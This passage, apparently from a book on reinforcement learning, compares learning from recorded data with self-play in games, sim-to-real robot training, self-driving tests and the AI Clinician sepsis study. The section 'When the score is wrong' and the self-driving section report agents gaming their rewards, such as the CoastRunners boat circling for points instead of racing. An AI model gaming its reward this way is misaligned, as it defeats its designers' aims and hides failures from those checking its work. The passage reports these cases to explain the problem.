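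Methods that build a model of the environment and run the policy inside it did badly in the more complex environments, but they have since improved. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes one such method, energy-based transition models, as the state of the art on DOPE, a widely used set of simulated control tasks.

DOPE tests estimates for two uses: judging how good a policy is and choosing among policies. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists its measures: the error in the estimated value, how well the estimates rank the policies, and how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one available. An estimator that rates every policy ten points too high is unreliable for deciding whether to replace the doctors' policy, but it still ranks the candidates correctly.

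Ranking policies by estimated value can work very well. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the correlation between estimated and true rankings was above 0.9 on most simulated tasks for two algorithms that stay close to the recorded behaviour. It was quite low on the hardest tasks for a less cautious algorithm, whose policies most needed checking.

Researchers know all this only because they could run the policies. Voloshin and colleagues found each policy's true value by running it 10,000 times. Engineers can also run a policy on a real robot, though fewer times. A robot that attempts one grasp a minute makes 100 attempts in under two hours, enough to measure an 80% success rate with a standard error of four percentage points. If the estimate from the records had been 95%, the engineers would know the same day that it was wrong, and they could add the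 new attempts to the data. Hospital researchers would need an approved trial to check for the same error.

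## Experiments in games: what cheap trials provide, and what happens without them

The strongest game-playing agents learned from far more trials than any hospital could run. Researchers have also trained agents on recorded games alone, to see how well they play without learning by trial and error.

### What a game provides

In chess, the rules determine exactly how each move changes the board, whereas nobody can calculate a patient's exact condition four hours after a dose. The rules also determine who has won, so the reward is easy to define. A lost game uses only computing time, and the program can then start another.

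Engineers can also run many games at once. An early version of OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team battle game Dota 2, ran on 128,000 processor cores and played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day.

### Self-play

In *self-play*, a program learns by playing both sides of a game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without seeing any human games. Its neural network starts with random settings. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each legal move and a value v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

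Before each move, the program uses the rules to look ahead. It runs 800 short simulations, which favour moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. It then picks a move at random, in proportion to how often the simulations tried each one. The program also adds some noise to the network's probabilities, so that it sometimes explores moves it would otherwise ignore. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, and the program adjusts the network to reduce

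(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here π(a) is the share of simulations that tried move a. (The formula leaves out a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large.)

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predicts a result of 0.1. The simulations try A 200 times, B 560 times and C 40 times, so the program plays B with a probability of 70%. If it goes on to win, the training step moves the prediction from 0.1 towards 1 and the three probabilities towards 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. In a similar position, the network will then give B a higher probability before the search begins, and the search can look further ahead after that move. The program plays its next games against itself using the improved network, so its opponent improves at the same rate.

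Even millions of games cover only a tiny fraction of the possible positions in chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, puts their number at about 10⁴⁷. Self-play works anyway because the program trains on the positions its own moves lead to. If it overrates a move, it plays that move, loses and corrects the estimate. The data always come from a recent version of the policy, so the coverage ratio stays close to 1.

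AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. After nine hours it played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72.

Medicine has no equivalent of self-play. A program can play both sides in chess because it has the rules, but it has no such rules for how a disease responds to treatment.

### How much practice the agents needed

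Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Atari video games for 200 million steps per game, following a standard schedule from a 2015 paper by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues. AlphaZero trained for only hours because 5,000 specialised processors generated its games. OpenAI (2019) reported a total of 45,000 years of play for OpenAI Five.

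| Agent | Game | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Atari agents | Each Atari game | 200 million steps |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million games in 9 hours |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | 24 million games in 12 hours |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million games in 34 hours |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 45,000 years of play in 10 months |

If each chess game were one patient, AlphaZero would have needed 44 million patients, about 2,300 times as many as in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data. A hospital that treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year would take 44,000 years to see that many. If the program dosed only the first 1% at random, about 44,000 more of those 440,000 patients would die than under the best policy, based on survival rates in the ICU-Sepsis model.

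A dosing problem may need far less practice than chess, but the rough count for ICU-Sepsis was still 350,000 patients, far too many for learning by trial and error.

OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the Dota 2 world champions two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public, although 3,140 of those games were counted as wins because the human teams abandoned them.

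The program learned best from fresh games. In small-scale tests, training on each piece of play two or three times halved the speed of learning, and training on it eight times seemed to prevent the program from ever playing well. Berner and colleagues used an algorithm designed for new data, so we can learn little from these results about algorithms designed for fixed records. But they show how much some successful methods depend on a constant supply of new trials.

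### Learning from another agent's games

Fujimoto and colleagues found that an agent trained on another agent's data did much worse than the agent that collected it. Ostrovski and colleagues tested how general this was on 57 Atari games. They built two Q-learning agents that were identical except for their random starting values. The active agent played, and both agents trained on the data from its games in the same order. The passive agent played only when the researchers tested it.

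The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well, even though the same data were enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different moves in, on average, more than 75% of recorded states. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training. Pong was an exception. It has only three possible moves, and a wrong one often does no lasting damage.

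One possible explanation was that errors spread from one state to another through the Q-learning updates. To test this, the researchers gave the passive agent the targets the active agent had calculated. This stopped the overestimation, but the passive agent's play improved only slightly. They concluded that the main cause was the network's inaccurate estimates of the value of moves the active agent had rarely made.

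In another experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues copied an agent that already played well. They stopped the original from learning, let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the original's games. The copy started out equally skilled but quickly lost that skill in all but the easiest games. This happened even when it only had to learn to predict the returns in the recorded games. Its predictions for typical recorded moves became accurate, but it overestimated the returns from some rare moves and then chose them. A model that predicts recorded outcomes well can therefore still produce a bad policy.

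The passive agent came closer to matching the active agent's score when the active agent made more random moves, which made the data more varied. Having the game randomly repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one made no substantial difference. By the same logic, the coverage of medical records improves when doctors treat similar patients differently, but not when similar patients respond differently to the same treatment.

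The gap also shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own games, and it disappeared at 50%. In a hospital, collecting such data would mean treating patients with a partly trained policy.

The agents in this study used ordinary Q-learning without pessimism. The results show why methods such as CQL and IQL are needed, but not how well they work.

### RL Unplugged

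RL Unplugged provides recorded data for comparing methods that learn without running new trials. Two of its main collections cover 46 Atari games and nine simulated control tasks, according to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021). For some tasks, researchers may choose their algorithm's settings by running policies in the simulator, while for others they must use only the records.

*Replay across Experiments* (2023) describes three of the control datasets. One contains 3,000 episodes of a simulated human figure learning to run, and the other two contain 1,500 episodes each of a simulated arm putting a ball or a peg into a hole. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. DeepMind's researchers removed two-thirds of the successful episodes so that an algorithm would have to learn from records with a lower rate of success.

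*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out that all the data in RL Unplugged come from agents that learned online. These agents made many mistakes, and the data include the consequences. Doctors avoid most such mistakes, so their records contain much less information about bad actions. The survey also notes that few offline tests include chance events or conditions that change over time, although both are common in healthcare. A good result on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will work on hospital records.

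### StarCraft from human games

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the medical problem because its data come from people. It uses 1.4 million recorded games of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other. The recorded players were in the top 22%, and their games total more than 30 years of play. The program is not allowed to play games to collect training data, but researchers may run test games to choose its settings.

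Mathieu and colleagues rated the trained agents on the Elo scale, which chess players also use, and tested them against a program built into the game:

| Agent | Elo rating | Wins against the built-in program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Offline Q-learning | Not rated | 0% |
| Imitation | 1380 | 88% |
| Imitation, then further training on top players' wins | 1485 | 95% |
| Best offline agent | 1578 | 95% |
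| AlphaStar, with online practice | 2968 | 100% |

Based on Elo ratings, the best offline agent should win about three in four games against the imitation agent, but only about one in 3,000 against AlphaStar, an earlier DeepMind program that first imitated human players and then practised online. Online practice does not explain the whole gap, because AlphaStar also used several orders of magnitude more computing power and a separate network for each of the game's three races.

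The successful agents stayed close to human play. The best one learned to imitate the players and predict who would win, then used both skills to search ahead during a game. When the researchers used this kind of search repeatedly during training to improve the policy, the policy became worse and soon relied on a few overrated actions, although the same method, MuZero Unplugged, had worked well on RL Unplugged. Several offline algorithms, including the one Fujimoto and colleagues had proposed, did no better than imitation.

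One reason is that even 1.4 million games contain almost none of the possible choices. A StarCraft player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with at most 18 in an Atari game. Another reason is that a win is a crude measure of good play, because it also depends on the opponent. A beginner who beat another beginner would still lose to a professional who lost to another professional. Survival is a similarly crude measure of treatment, because it also depends on how ill the patient was.

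The size of the dataset mattered as well as the quality of play. In one comparison, an agent that imitated all the selected players won 84% of its games against the built-in program. An agent that imitated only the best players, with about 65,000 recorded episodes instead of 2.8 million, won 65%. An agent that learned from everyone first and then from the best players' wins won 89%. Training on a tenth of the full dataset worked nearly as well as training on all of it, but a tenth is still about 14 times as many episodes as Gottesman and colleagues had patients.

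StarCraft also hides information, because players see only what is near their own units. They send out scouts and remember what they find, but most of the agents had no such memory. If a player prepared for an attack that a scout had discovered two minutes earlier, the agent would see the preparation but not the reason for it. The record does include the earlier part of the game, and when Mathieu and colleagues gave the imitation agent a suitable memory and trained it for twice as long, its win rate rose from 84% to 89%. A program can't recover a doctor's bedside impression this way if nobody recorded it.

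### Minecraft inside a learned model

Another way to replace trials is to learn a simulator from the records and let the agent practise in it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this with Minecraft in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Minecraft is a game in which players explore a three-dimensional world and make tools from what they find. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

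The data were 2,541 hours of video of paid players using an ordinary mouse and keyboard. Hafner and colleagues first trained a *world model*, a simulator learned from data, to predict the next image from the previous images and the player's actions. They then trained the agent to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model. A penalty for departing too far from the imitated policy kept the agent's behaviour close to what the model was trained on.

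The researchers trained the agent's policy partly on recordings in which players completed useful tasks, but they trained the world model to predict unselected play. If they had trained the world model on the successful recordings, it would have learned that attempts usually succeed. A model of sepsis built mainly from survivors' records would similarly overestimate how often patients survive.

The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 new worlds for 60 minutes each. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of the tests and an iron pickaxe, which it needs to mine diamonds, in 29%. An imitation agent based on Google's Gemma 3 model made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of the tests. Hafner and colleagues report that no earlier agent had found diamonds by learning only from records. VPT, an older agent, had learned from about 100 times as many hours of video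 but rarely got further than making sticks.

To test Dreamer 4's world model separately, the researchers asked a person to carry out 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person completed 14, compared with five in the best rival model. In the rival model, large structures appeared after the person had placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model also had flaws, as it used only the last 9.6 seconds of play to predict what came next, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed without reason.

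Practice in the real game still seems much more effective. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier Dreamer that learned by playing Minecraft, without human data. Every agent in that study found diamonds within 100 million steps. The comparison is approximate, because finding a diamond at some point in training is easier than finding one in a given hour.

Experiments in StarCraft and Minecraft show that agents can learn complicated skills from large, varied records that contain most of what the players saw, but they provide little evidence about safety. Finding diamonds in seven of 1,000 attempts is progress in Minecraft because the failures harmed nobody, whereas a treatment policy has to be at least as good as the doctors from its first patient.

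### When the score is wrong

An agent may also learn to earn points in a way its designers did not intend. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that OpenAI had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, even though its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race.

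Anyone watching the game could see the problem. The damage was only simulated, and the designers could change the reward and train the agent again. Berner and colleagues faced a similar risk with OpenAI Five, because they rewarded it for intermediate achievements, such as collecting resources, as well as for winning. But they could count its wins to check whether those intermediate rewards led to good play.

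The same kind of flaw is harder to find in a treatment policy that nobody has used. Suppose researchers reward a program for keeping blood pressure in the normal range. A large dose of a vasopressor can achieve that, but the patient may lose a finger. Off-policy evaluation would give a high value to a policy that prescribes such doses, because it estimates the same faulty reward. To find the flaw before treating anyone, researchers would also have to estimate outcomes such as amputations and deaths, using records that include them.

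## Experiments with robots: training in simulation and testing on the machine

A controller trained in a simulator usually performs worse on the real robot, and engineers call this loss the *simulation-to-reality gap*. They can measure the gap by running the robot and have found several ways to shrink it.

### From equations to a flying drone

Swift, a drone that beat human racing champions, is a good example of the procedure. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) began with a *physics simulator*, a program that uses equations of motion to calculate, in small time steps, how a machine responds to each command. Theirs covered the propellers, air resistance, motors and falling battery voltage. They fitted many of the equations' constants to measurements from real flights.

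They then flew 100 simulated drones at once and trained a single policy on all the flights. The policy earned rewards for approaching the next gate and keeping it in the camera's view, and lost 5 points for crashing. Training took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation.

Next, the researchers flew the real drone for about 50 seconds and compared the flight with the simulator's predictions. They added the differences, including the drone's errors in estimating its own position, to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. A second round of corrections had almost no effect.

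A hospital could not easily copy this last step, because it would have to treat patients with the new policy to find the simulator's errors.

### Training for many possible worlds

Many engineers also vary the simulator's properties during training, which is called *domain randomization*. The aim is to find the policy that does best on average:

max over π of E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is a list of uncertain properties, such as friction and mass, and J(π, ξ) is the expected return in a simulator with those properties. E_ξ averages this return over the range the engineers chose. The program can draw new values at the start of each episode, as *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) describes. *TRANSIC* (2024), for example, multiplies the mass and friction of objects by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5.

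Suppose a delivery robot has to take a corner with a radius of one metre, and nobody knows how slippery the floor is. The robot skids if it goes faster than √(μ × 9.8) metres per second, where μ is the friction. The limit is therefore 1.4 on a wet floor (μ = 0.2), 2.2 on a dusty floor (0.5) and 2.8 on a dry floor (0.8). The robot earns ten times its speed if it gets round the corner and loses 20 points if it skids. All three floors are equally common in the simulator:

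| Speed | Wet | Dusty | Dry | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.4 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2.2 | −20 | 22 | 22 | 8 |
| 2.8 | −20 | −20 | 28 | −4 |

In a simulator with only a dry floor, the robot would learn to corner at 2.8 metres per second, and it would skid on the other two floors. With domain randomization, it learns to corner at 1.4 metres per second. At this slower speed, it earns 14 points on a dry floor, where it could earn 28.

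A good average score does not guarantee safety on every floor. If a skid scored 0 instead of −20, the middle speed would have the highest average, 14.7, but at that speed the robot would skid whenever the floor was wet.

Measuring the floor first can make the policy less cautious. If the engineers find that μ is at least 0.5, they can leave out the wet floor, and the robot learns to corner at 2.2. For precise work, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important properties as accurately as practical, then randomizing what remains uncertain. *PIN-WM* (2025) adds that drawing every property uniformly from a wide range produces many worlds that could not exist, which makes learning harder and the policy more cautious. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) proposes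 another remedy, letting a cautious policy adapt to the real robot under safety constraints.

Varying the simulated physics during training can greatly improve a robot's performance in the real world. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), a real robot arm trained this way pushed a puck to a target in 89% of 28 attempts. It succeeded in only 48% of 27 attempts when the puck's friction had stayed fixed during training.

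Engineers also vary what the robot's camera sees. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared five such variations for robot arms. Changing the camera's position and the table's height helped more on real tasks than changing the background, the lighting or the clutter on the table. Varying all five together worked best.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

In 2019, OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). An existing program worked out the sequence of turns, and the learned policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

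The researchers sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one, then adjusted the simulator until the simulated joints moved as much like the real ones as possible. They randomized the cube's friction and elasticity rather than trying to measure them. Training began with a single version of the simulator, and an algorithm widened the ranges of the randomized values as the policy improved. Over several months, training covered about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

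They tested the method first on an easier task, which was to turn a block to as many as 50 target positions in a row:

| Randomization during training | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ranges set by the researchers | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Ranges widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Ranges widened automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

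The policy in the first row did slightly better in simulation than the one in the second row but much worse on the real hand, so choosing between them by their simulated scores would have led to the wrong choice.

In ten trials with the cube, the best policy completed a full scramble twice and at least half of a scramble six times. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one. With so few trials, the true success rate for a full scramble could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The cube in these trials had built-in sensors. When the hand relied on cameras alone, it never completed a full scramble.

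The policy had a memory, so caution slowed it down less. In simulation, it became faster over the first few moves of each attempt, and it slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory or changed the physics. They concluded that it was learning the properties of the particular hand and cube during the attempt. In the same way, a delivery robot with a memory could enter the corner slowly, sense how well its wheels gripped and then speed up.

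The gap between simulation and the real machine can also return when the machine changes. An older block-turning policy averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but only 4.0 when the researchers ran it again after modifying the hand and the simulator.

### Walking on ground nobody simulated

The best evidence that simulated training can work outside the simulated conditions comes from four-legged robots. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot trained to walk without cameras, using only joint sensors and a body-motion sensor.

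Researchers first trained a teacher policy that was given the exact shape of the simulated ground and the places where each foot touched it. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher from recent readings of the robot's own sensors. This is possible because a simulator provides the full state of its world, which no hospital record can provide for a patient.

All the simulated ground was rigid, yet the real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water. On moss it averaged 0.45 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for an older, hand-designed controller. It could climb steps of up to 13.4 centimetres while carrying 10 kilograms, nearly a quarter of its own weight, although it had never carried a load in training. In a competition to explore underground spaces, the policy controlled two robots during four one-hour missions without a failure.

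A walking robot gets constant feedback from its sensors, so if a foot slips, the next movement can correct it. A doctor who gives a wrong dose may not see the effect for hours, and by then it may be too late to correct the error.

### Drone racing since 2023

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. Four of its ten losses followed a collision with a gate, four followed a collision with the opponent, and in the other two it was slower. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested several methods in simulations with altered physics or noisy sensors. A policy trained with domain randomization could not finish a single lap, while the policy trained in their corrected simulator finished in every condition.

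Domain randomization did better in later work. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Kaufmann and colleagues had corrected their simulator using external cameras that tracked the drone's position, but the organisers in Abu Dhabi did not allow such cameras. Bahnam and colleagues therefore varied most of the drone's simulated properties by 40% or 50% during training. Their drone won a knockout tournament against three human world champions, although none of its opponents recorded a finishing time against it and the drone itself did not record one in the final.

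The most reliable policy succeeded in 88% of 43 real flights, and faster policies were less reliable. The simulator predicted lap times well but not crash rates, because it did not accurately model the errors in the drone's vision that sometimes caused crashes. A simulator can therefore predict a policy's usual performance accurately and still mispredict its failures, which matter most in medicine.

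In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained in simulation flew real drones without any further training. Its best lap took 5.10 seconds, compared with 5.19 for a champion pilot. The drones flew in an indoor arena where 42 cameras tracked them, so the policy did not have to work out its position from an onboard camera.

### Where simulated training works and fails

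In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues graded published work on six levels, from testing only in simulation to use in commercial products. They warn that the grades are partly subjective because many papers describe only a single real-world trial.

Four-legged walking is among the most mature uses, and several companies have built learned controllers into their robots. Walking on the ground is fairly stable and easy to simulate, and engineers can reward the robot for any progress. Robots have also learned to grasp objects, turn them in the hand and assemble parts. In these tasks, engineers can usually list the objects and goals in advance.

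Simulated training works less well when a task depends on complicated contact. A tiny error in the simulated shape or friction of a peg can determine whether it slides into a hole or jams. Cloth and other soft materials are also difficult to model. Engineers cannot even list all the objects and tasks a robot will encounter in a cluttered home.

Tang and colleagues found few successes in tasks where robots and people cooperate physically, such as handing over an object. People are hard to simulate, and practice with them takes a lot of their time because someone has to take part in every trial. Of the robot problems in the survey, this is the most like medicine.

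### Demonstrations and supervised practice

When simulation fails, engineers often collect *demonstrations*, in which a person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the camera images and commands. The robot's software learns to imitate these recordings and then practises on the real machine under supervision.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a well-known method that learns from demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. Its developers reported almost perfect success on most of their tasks after one to two and a half hours of practice. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compared HIL-SERL with newer methods on five real tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. For each task, the researchers recorded 20 successful demonstrations. The robot then practised on its own,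 and a person took over with a hand-held controller when it needed correcting.

The corrections are valuable because they cover the robot's own mistakes. Suppose the peg is never more than two millimetres from the hole in the demonstrations, but the robot drifts five millimetres away. The demonstrations don't cover that position, so the robot may drift further. When a person guides it back, the correction adds an example of how to recover. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive Atari agents benefited similarly from data from their own play.

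*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes HIL-SERL and similar methods for making the robot learn the whole task by reinforcement learning, including the easy parts. It also argues that training does not explicitly prepare the robot for changes in what its camera sees.

In *π\*0.6*, Physical Intelligence (2025) trained a large model to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The model first learned through offline reinforcement learning, then practised each task on real robots while people corrected it. A value function estimates whether each recorded action was better or worse than expected, and the model learns to favour the better ones. The robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the work completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

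As *Physical AI* (2026) explains, the model does not change after every action. Engineers collect a batch of attempts, update the model offline and test it on the robot before collecting more. Each round of training therefore resembles learning from hospital records, but the engineers can check the result before they continue.

### Learned simulators

A robot can also learn a world model from its own experience and practise inside that model. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues used this method to teach a four-legged robot to roll off its back, stand up and walk after about an hour of physical practice. The robot kept collecting data as it moved, which soon exposed any mistakes in the model that made a bad movement look good.

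*PIN-WM* combines learning with known physics to model how objects move when a robot pushes them. *Physical AI* describes using a world model to compare possible actions before the robot moves and reject those likely to cause a collision or spill. But it warns that a policy may exploit the model's errors, so engineers still need to measure results on the real machine.

### Robot demonstrations compared with hospital records

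Engineers collect robot demonstrations so that a program can learn from them. They choose the tasks, vary the starting positions and record the same kind of camera images the robot will later use. If the robot often drops glass cups, they can record 50 more demonstrations with glass cups the next day.

Hospitals keep records to care for patients and to bill for treatment. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so the record of a test can indicate how ill a patient seemed, whatever the result. Researchers who need more examples of a rare dose have to either wait for doctors to give it or run a trial.

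The results of a robot's actions are also easier to interpret. Engineers can see within seconds whether a robot has broken a cup, and they can put an identical cup in the same place and try again. A patient's death may follow dozens of decisions by different doctors, and nobody can repeat the hospital stay with another treatment.

Hospital records provide more data. Gottesman and colleagues had data on thousands of patients, while *ReF-HIL* used 20 demonstrations for each task. But the robot needed so few only because it could practise afterwards.

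### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are robots whose mistakes can injure bystanders. Companies can record enormous amounts of human driving, and the simplest way to test a new policy on these logs is to replay a recorded scene with the policy controlling one car. The other cars follow their recorded paths whatever that car does. If it brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. A real driver would probably have slowed down, but the log contains no evidence of that.

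Engineers therefore need simulated traffic that reacts. One solution is self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that the traffic then improves along with the policy, as the opponent does when a program learns Go by self-play.

The best-known example is Gigaflow, which Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues described in 2025. Its policy learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with no human data, and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. Results vary greatly between simulators and policies. The agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) crashed about once every 30 minutes. For comparison, a person who drives for an hour a day and crashes once in ten years drives about 3,650 hours between crashes.

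*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas for use in Tartu, Estonia. In the researchers' test scenes, the policies nearly always turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections without collisions. But they ignored stop signs and, like the agent in CoastRunners, exploited the reward, in this case at traffic-light stop lines. They also relied too much on other cars to cooperate.

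That last fault is to be expected from self-play. A policy trained only against copies of itself can learn to pull out in front of another car because the copy always brakes, but a human driver may not. *SPACeR* (2025) calls such differences from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It addresses them by rewarding the policy for driving like a model trained on human data.

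Another approach is to build simulated scenes from real recordings. *SimScale* (2025) trains driving policies on both real and simulated data, including simulated examples of recovering from mistakes. Such scenes can cover dangerous situations that human drivers rarely get into. Simulating the car's cameras for self-play would also be useful, but *SimScale* notes that cost and limited realism still make this difficult.

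Reinforcement learning on real roads has been cautious. Tang and colleagues describe a car that was trained to follow a lane by maximizing the distance it drove before its safety driver took over. In another project, researchers tested a learned cruise-control policy for smoothing traffic on 100 vehicles, with fixed limits on its commands for safety.

Companies normally test self-driving cars in stages, first on closed tracks, then on public roads with a safety driver, and finally without one in a limited area. Supervision can fail, however. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and investigators found that the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

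Later stages can provide much stronger evidence than any simulator. In 2025, researchers at the self-driving company Waymo analysed 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver and reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. Comparing death rates takes even more driving because deaths are so rare. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the national rate.

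## Studies of hospital records

Medical researchers usually learn a treatment policy from some patients' records and judge it on the records of others, without using it to treat anyone. They have no equivalent of the miles Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver.

### The AI Clinician

In the best-known study of this kind, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues learned a policy from 17,083 intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. They tested it on 79,073 stays in 128 other intensive-care units across the United States.

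Komorowski and colleagues used a set-up much like that of Gottesman and colleagues, with four-hour blocks, 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and 100 points for survival and minus 100 for death. They used up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of sepsis and judged survival after 90 days. They described each block by 48 variables, used a clustering program to sort the blocks into 750 states, and set the discount factor to 0.99. They called the learned policy the AI Clinician.

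As in ICU-Sepsis, the researchers built the model by counting moves between states, then calculated the best policy in it. They left out moves that appeared fewer than five times, so that the policy would choose among treatments doctors gave fairly often. They also excluded patients whose doctors had apparently stopped treatment because it seemed futile, since those decisions no longer aimed at survival.

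The researchers repeated the procedure with 500 different groupings of the data and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on Boston patients set aside for testing. The other units had not recorded 90-day survival, so the outcome there was survival to discharge. In those units, weighted importance sampling gave this policy a score of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

The improvement is too large to be credible. In these units, 16.4% of patients died. If their data covered about 14 blocks, as in Boston, discounting multiplies the final reward by about 0.87. The doctors should then score 0.87 × (83.6 − 16.4), or about 58, which is close to the estimate. A policy that saved every patient would score about 87, so a score of 84.5 implies that different doses of two familiar treatments would cut mortality from 16% to less than 2%. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts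 to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

On average, the AI Clinician's policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. The American CLOVERS trial, which reported in 2023, compared a similar general strategy with more generous use of fluid in 1,563 patients. By day 90, 14.0% of patients in the group given less fluid had died before going home, compared with 14.9% in the group given more. Chance could easily explain this difference. CLOVERS did not test the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients, but its results do not suggest a benefit close to the one estimated for the policy.

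### When doctors and the policy agree

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as doses departed from the recommendations in either direction. The same pattern can appear even when the dose makes no difference, so it is not direct evidence that following the policy saves lives.

Suppose that 600 patients are mildly ill and 400 severely ill. Doctors and the policy usually agree about the mild cases, most of whom need no vasopressor. They agree less often about the severe cases, whose doses are large and change often:

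| | Deaths, dose as recommended | Deaths, other dose |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mild | 24 of 480 (5%) | 6 of 120 (5%) |
| Severe | 48 of 120 (40%) | 112 of 280 (40%) |
| All | 72 of 600 (12%) | 118 of 400 (29.5%) |

Patients who received the recommended dose died less than half as often as the others only because fewer of them were severely ill. Researchers can compare similarly ill patients if the records show how ill each patient was. But whether a patient's treatment matches a policy can also depend on signs that nobody recorded, as the choice of dose did in the earlier example of confounding.

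Another weakness of the AI Clinician's graphs was that they averaged the difference between the actual and recommended doses over a patient's whole stay. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) acknowledged that a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match. When the researchers added up the differences without letting them cancel, the graphs changed.

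### A policy of no treatment

In the original study, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a sign that the study's model or its method of evaluating policies was flawed.

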